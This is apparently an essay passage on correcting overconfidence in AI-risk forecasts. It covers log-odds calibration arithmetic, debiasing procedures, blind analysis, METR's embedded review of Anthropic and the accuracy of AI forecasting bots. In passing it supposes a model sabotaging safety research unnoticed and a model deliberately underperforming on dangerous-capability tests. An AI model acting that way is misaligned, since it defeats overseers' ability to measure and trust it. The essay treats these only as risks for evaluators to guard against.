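It is also hard to know what to do about a judgement that was careless to begin with. Christensen discusses work by Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz, who compare two principles. Under the first, your confidence should match how reliable your guesses are. Someone who usually guesses well could then be 80% confident in an answer that their evidence plainly contradicts. Under the second, which Sliwa and Horowitz prefer, you start from the answer the evidence favours and adjust your confidence for how reliably you assess such evidence. This avoids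 justifying confidence in a careless guess, but it is hard to follow, because a biased person may be unable to tell which answer the evidence favours. Miriam Schoenfield has raised difficulties for this and other proposals.

People's estimates of their own reliability can also be biased. If they correct such an estimate with another judgement of their own, they have to ask how reliable that judgement is, and so on. In practice, they can stop this regress by checking an external record of their scored forecasts, much as a pilot can check an oxygen detector instead of judging for themselves whether low oxygen has impaired their thinking.

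### The arithmetic of a correction

Suppose a forecaster has a long record in which only 70% of the events they called 90% likely happened. A natural correction is to multiply the log-odds of every forecast by the same factor. At 90%, the odds are 9 to 1, and their natural logarithm is 2.197. At 70%, the odds are 7 to 3, and the logarithm is 0.847. The factor is therefore

0.847 ÷ 2.197 ≈ 0.386, or about 0.39.

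If the forecaster now says 99%, the odds are 99 to 1 and the log-odds are 4.595. Multiplying by 0.386 gives 1.77, or odds of about 5.9 to 1, which is a probability of 85%. A forecast of 10% becomes 30%, because the correction moves both low and high probabilities toward 50%. So someone who was 99% sure that AI would cause a catastrophe should become less worried, and someone who was 99% sure that it wouldn't should become more worried.

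This version of the correction moves every forecast towards 50%, where the log-odds are zero. That may be reasonable for a mixed set of yes-or-no questions, but it is a strange starting point for the extinction of humanity. A more general formula moves forecasts towards some other probability, *b*:

corrected log-odds = log-odds of *b* + 0.386 × (log-odds of the forecast − log-odds of *b*).

The table applies it with two values of *b*. The 1% is only an illustration.

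| Original forecast | Corrected towards 50% | Corrected towards 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 26% |
| 90% | 70% | 12% |
| 20% (worried group's final median) | 37% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 2.5% |
| 0.12% (sceptics' final median) | 7% | 0.44% |

If the starting point is 50%, members of the worried group who admitted to overconfidence would have to nearly double their estimate of the risk from AI. If it is 1%, they would have to cut their estimate by more than four-fifths. The sceptics' estimate would rise in both cases, but by very different amounts. People told only to be less confident therefore can't know whether to become more or less afraid of AI.

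Correcting towards 1% would also reduce the disagreement between the two groups from a factor of about 167 to about eight, but nobody would have learned anything about AI. The formula brings any two forecasts closer together when both people apply it with the same factor and starting point, even if one of them was already well calibrated.

The correction also depends on a record of short-range forecasts being relevant to forecasts about 2100, but short-range accuracy had no link with beliefs about long-term risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. A record of forecasts near 90% is weak evidence of how someone uses probabilities near 0.1%, which would take thousands of resolved questions to check. Forecasters who have already lowered their confidence after reading about bias would be correcting twice.

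Very small probabilities pose a further problem because the way researchers ask for them can change the answer enormously. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a survey in which several hundred members of the public gave a 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When asked again after seeing the true probabilities of eight or ten unlikely events, they gave a median of 1 in 30 million. Corrected towards 50% with the factor of 0.386, the first answer becomes 18% and the second 0.13%.

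In follow-up work, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, and several people chose the lowest remaining probability. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely. When the tournament results came out, an institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among experts and superforecasters, but in 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tested either group.

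Even a forecaster with a long and relevant record would have to choose a starting point, and that choice can revive the original dispute. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Two people could therefore accept that they are equally overconfident, apply the same formula, and still disagree.

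## Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The remedies with the best evidence can work even when people don't notice their own bias. Averaging independent forecasts reduces error even if every forecaster feels objective, and analysts who choose their methods before seeing a result can't adjust them to suit it. Outside reviewers have found mistakes in AI companies' risk reports, but nobody has tested whether outside review makes the companies' conclusions more accurate. Forecasting models are now nearly as accurate as professional forecasters on short-range questions, though the models may make the same errors as one another.

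### Procedures for individuals and teams

Considering the opposite means asking whether you would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this remedy for myside bias in *Considering the Opposite* (1984). Students with firm views on the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deterred murder and another suggesting that it didn't. Without special instructions, they became more convinced of what they already believed, and asking them to be objective and unbiased didn't help. The effect disappeared when the researchers told students to consider the opposite.

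The plea probably failed because the students already felt objective and saw nothing to change, whereas the question gave them a specific task. A similar task can improve calibration. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that people's confidence matched their accuracy more closely after they wrote down a reason their chosen answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason it was right made no difference.

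A critic who dismisses a benchmark on which an AI system did well could ask whether they would have found the same flaws if the system had done badly. In both experiments, the researchers made sure participants asked this question. Outside an experiment, people have to remember to ask it themselves, and those who most need to may be the least likely to think of it.

Starting from a reference class helps with a different error, ignoring how similar cases usually turn out. If a safety team expects an experiment to take six weeks, but its last ten experiments took on average 1.8 times as long as planned, the team should start from about 11 weeks and adjust that estimate only for a specific reason. Because the correction comes from the team's record, its members can apply it without admitting that they are optimistic.

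The tutorial that Chang and colleagues tested in forecasting tournaments included this advice, but it taught other methods too. A survey of people who built forecasting bots for a Metaculus contest in autumn 2025 offers weaker support. Among the prizewinners, 40% of the top 15 said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower-ranked half, but careful builders probably did other things better too. The method works better for project schedules than for AI catastrophe, where people can't agree on a reference class.

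In a premortem, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. This makes it easier to voice doubts, because everyone has been asked to explain a failure. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked 178 students to assess a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence more than other ways of criticising the plan did. Nobody carried out the plan, so the experiment can't show whether the lower confidence was more accurate. For a safety team, the list of reasons may be the most useful result. A team that imagines a model sabotaging its research unnoticed for a year has to say which safeguard failed, and can then test that safeguard.

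A scored public record keeps forecasters from misremembering what they predicted and makes misses harder to explain away. Seeing one's scores doesn't guarantee improvement, as the mixed results on calibration feedback suggest. But readers can use the record to correct for a forecaster's past errors even if the forecaster learns nothing from it. The record works best if someone else chooses the questions, since forecasters who choose their own can avoid the ones they expect to get wrong.

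### Combining forecasts

Averaging people's forecasts is mathematically guaranteed to produce a Brier score (lower is better) no worse than the average of their individual scores. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 90%. If it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.585 and the 75% forecast scores 0.5625. Either way, the average forecast beats their average score by 0.0225, though it can still score worse than the better of the two individual forecasts.

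How much a group gains depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, such as next year's best score on a benchmark. Each person's error has a typical size *s*, and any two people's errors have a correlation of *r*. If the errors have no overall tilt, the typical error of the average is

*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

As the group grows, the (1 − *r*)/*n* term shrinks because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but the *r* term stays the same. The table shows how much of an individual's typical error remains.

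| Correlation between errors | 3 people | 25 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 68% | 48% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 93% | 90% | 89% |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. It may be much higher on questions about the pace of AI, since one general misjudgement can affect every benchmark forecast. At a correlation of 0.8, adding 22 people to a group of three hardly helps, and the group would gain more from adding a few people who reason from different evidence. Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares.

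Teams can keep their errors more independent by having everyone write down a forecast before any discussion. Otherwise, the first number someone mentions may anchor the rest. Members can still revise their forecasts afterwards, and the team can compare them with the originals to see how far the discussion moved them.

### Fixing the analysis before seeing the result

Researchers often preregister a study by recording their predictions and analysis plan before they collect data. This stops them from choosing, perhaps without realising it, whichever method gives the answer they hoped for. But a plan can't anticipate every problem. Many participants may drop out or misunderstand a question, and researchers who already know the result may handle the problem in the way that suits them.

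Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, recommend adding a second safeguard. A data manager receives the real data and hides the result, for example by shuffling the outcomes among participants. The analyst uses the altered data to look for problems, write the code and make every decision about the analysis. The analyst then registers the finished analysis before running it on the real data.

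Blind analysis protects against biased debugging, the habit of looking harder for mistakes when a result is unwelcome. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen ran into this problem when they repeated other researchers' experiments. The original researchers raised some reasonable concerns about data quality and coding errors, but only after seeing the new results, so nobody could judge those concerns impartially. In an earlier study they cite, analysts who worked blind departed from their plans less often than those who had only preregistered. That shows blinding makes plans easier to keep, but it doesn't measure how much more accurate the conclusions are.

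A company could use both safeguards for a staff survey on whether its newest model can do a junior researcher's job. Before sending the survey, the risk team would record the exact question, who will receive it, how to count blank or unclear answers, and what share of yes answers would change the risk verdict. A colleague outside the team could then prepare five versions of the data, each with a different share of yes answers, and the analyst would classify the unclear answers without knowing which version was real. Shuffling the replies wouldn't hide the result, because the share of yes answers would stay the same. If the question asked how many times faster AI makes people, the colleague could multiply every answer by the same secret number.

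These steps would have settled in advance how to treat the missing answer in Anthropic's February survey, but they wouldn't make the answers more accurate. Employees who overestimate how much time AI saves them would still do so.

Before a dangerous-capability test, the team would fix the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools available to the model and the score that triggers stronger safeguards. Each member would predict the score and give an 80% interval, which would build a calibration record over many tests. Graders would then mark a mix of unlabelled answers from the new model, an older model and human experts.

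The risk of bias is greatest when someone discovers that a task was faulty, because a team hoping for a low score has more reason to look for faults in the tasks the model passed. To prevent this, a colleague could shuffle the model names on each task's scores and restore them only after the team has decided which tasks to drop. This blinding would not help if the tasks were too easy to measure real danger, or if the model deliberately did badly.

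Companies can also set goals in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find them. The company set a deadline of 1 January 2027, said how it would compare the two, and expressed "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October. Readers can check the dates and the criterion, but they can't score "moderate confidence", and Anthropic graded its own work. Giving a probability, such as 65%, and using an outside grader would fix both problems.

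A threshold set in advance is of limited use without a sound, agreed way to measure it. Anthropic had defined what would count as a dangerous acceleration of its research, but the company and METR disagreed about whether its July models might have crossed that threshold.

### What access and independence can achieve

Outside reviewers see less than employees do unless a company gives them more access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to a Japanese news report on the agreement (Akinai, 2026), six METR staff received company computers, desks and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and they need special approval to see the models' internal design.

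The team can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. The company can demand redactions only for kinds of information agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, but it has the final say on what falls into those categories. METR may tell readers how much access it had. Anthropic's other reviewers have narrower rights, and those at the lowest level see only what the company chooses and need its approval to publish.

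Readers can't tell how much is missing from an assessment unless METR has the right to describe its access. They know the November assessment was heavily redacted because METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

A month before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

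Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. METR accepts free use of models from AI companies, which is worth a great deal of money. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. That programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR, but acknowledges having no proof.

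The last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access. Anthropic compares its embedded reviewers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. Anthropic has also turned down outside testing before. Ruberry (2026) reported in September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

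Gyges is right about METR's size and lack of power, and the agreement changes neither. The objection about friendships looks weaker after METR's critical autumn reviews of Anthropic, which a reviewer eager to please would be unlikely to publish. But reviewers willing to criticise a company can still miss the same things it does.

Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which has fewer links to the AI safety community but will be paid by the company it evaluates. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded reviewers should see or how they should report it.

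Legally required audits would at least stop companies from opting out. Illinois passed the first state law requiring large AI developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The forecasters behind *AI 2027* now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers before then.

Audits also need a standard to check against. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, but not whether passing them makes a model safe if researchers don't know that themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because the field has no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra wants companies to publish their evidence so that researchers can develop such methods. METR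 drew a related distinction in a statement about its early work, quoted in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, saying that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude and that the exercises were informal pilots.

### Do reviewers share the blind spots of those they review?

Research on the bias blind spot gives a good reason to use outside reviewers, because people notice bias in others more readily than in themselves. But they notice it mostly when they disagree with them. If a reviewer and a company share an assumption, for example that certain tests would expose a misaligned model, neither will suspect a conclusion based on it.

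Relying on the same information can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, passages missing from the public report, and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's team can now look things up directly in internal systems, which should make it less dependent on what the company chooses to hand over.

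Evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The people who know enough to assess an AI company's safety mostly trained in the same small field as its staff. An outsider from aviation or medicine might question more assumptions but understand less of the evidence.

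Comparing two separate reviews can give a rough estimate of how many errors reviewers miss. Suppose one team finds 12 errors in a risk report, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team caught half of the first team's 12 errors, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which suggests 20 errors. Together the teams found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. If both notice the same kinds of error, their lists will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

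A company could test its reviewers by adding known errors to a draft risk report and removing them before publication. If METR, Accenture and a team of engineers from another industry all missed the same errors, that would be direct evidence of a shared blind spot. The experiment would cost little compared with the $1 billion or more that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest in evaluation over five years.

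### Forecasting models as a second opinion

An AI forecasting model has no job or reputation to protect, and a forecaster can consult one in minutes. The model would be a valuable check if it were accurate and its errors differed from those of its users.

Models are now nearly as accurate as professional forecasters on short-range questions. Metaculus has run several contests in which a team of its professional forecasters and a team of the best bots answered the same questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2025 the professionals led by an average of 20 points a question, which means they typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, such as 61% if the bots gave it 50%.

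In early 2026 the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points over 99 questions, a gap of about 1% that could easily be due to chance. Nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than any single bot. Models have improved since then, so the best ones may now be ahead. But these questions resolved within months, so the contests don't show how well either side forecasts AI decades ahead.

Asking several models may add less than it seems to. Spiro gave three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that consulting all three is only slightly better than consulting one.

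That figure probably overstates how much the models think alike. Spiro measured the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Suppose every question is a coin toss, and two forecasters each miss the correct 50% by a typical 15 percentage points, independently of each other. Their gaps would still correlate at about 0.92, because both depend mostly on how the same coin lands. The comparison with human forecasters is only fair if researchers calculated the human figures in the same way.

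All three models overstated the chance of a yes outcome, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared error. Averaging their forecasts would still leave the result about 11 points too high. Spiro also suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data, because their errors across five subject areas resembled those people made before ChatGPT appeared. With only five areas to compare, the resemblance could be due to chance.

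Models may be least useful for forecasting scientific progress, which is close to what AI forecasters want to know. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on discoveries published after their training data ended. When asked whether a described advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49% of the time, while always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. The models were also overconfident, and GPT-5.4's predicted dates were about nine months too late on average.

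The late dates partly result from how the test works. Wu and colleagues asked for dates only for advances that had happened, so the questions left out plausible discoveries that are still years away. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would tend to give late dates on such a list. The yes-or-no questions were also unusually hard, since some false statements were slightly altered versions of real findings. Still, nobody should treat a model's opinion on the next AI breakthrough as an independent check without seeing its record on similar questions.

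Telling a model about its bias helps only a little, as with people. In Cho and Koshiyama's *OptimismBench* (2026), 16 models estimated the chance that something would succeed and, separately, the chance that it would fail. The two answers should add up to 100%. Cho and Koshiyama scored each model by how far its answers went above or below that total:

skew = chance of success + chance of failure − 100.

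They call a positive score optimistic, and 14 of the 16 models had one. But a model scores +10 whether it gives success 60% and failure 50% or success 50% and failure 60%. A positive score therefore shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but not that it is too hopeful. A habit of overrating whatever outcome the question mentions would also produce positive scores, and would fit the lean towards yes that Spiro found.

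When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to be too optimistic and asked it to correct for this, its average estimate fell by 3.6 percentage points, about a third of its 10-point skew. They tested the warning on only one model. Stating the base rate in the question removed the inconsistency completely, but only because the models repeated the number they were given, so a user who supplies a base rate from the wrong reference class will get a wrong answer.

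A model's estimate also depends heavily on how the user describes the situation. Replacing one unfavourable sentence with a favourable one, such as saying that a company's founder had ten years' experience rather than none, moved GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 26. Some movement is reasonable, since experience is relevant. But forecasters who describe a project in the terms that persuaded them may hear their own opinion repeated. They can reduce this risk by writing down their forecast first, giving the model a description that someone who disagrees with them would accept, and asking in separate conversations how likely the project is to succeed and how likely it is to fail.
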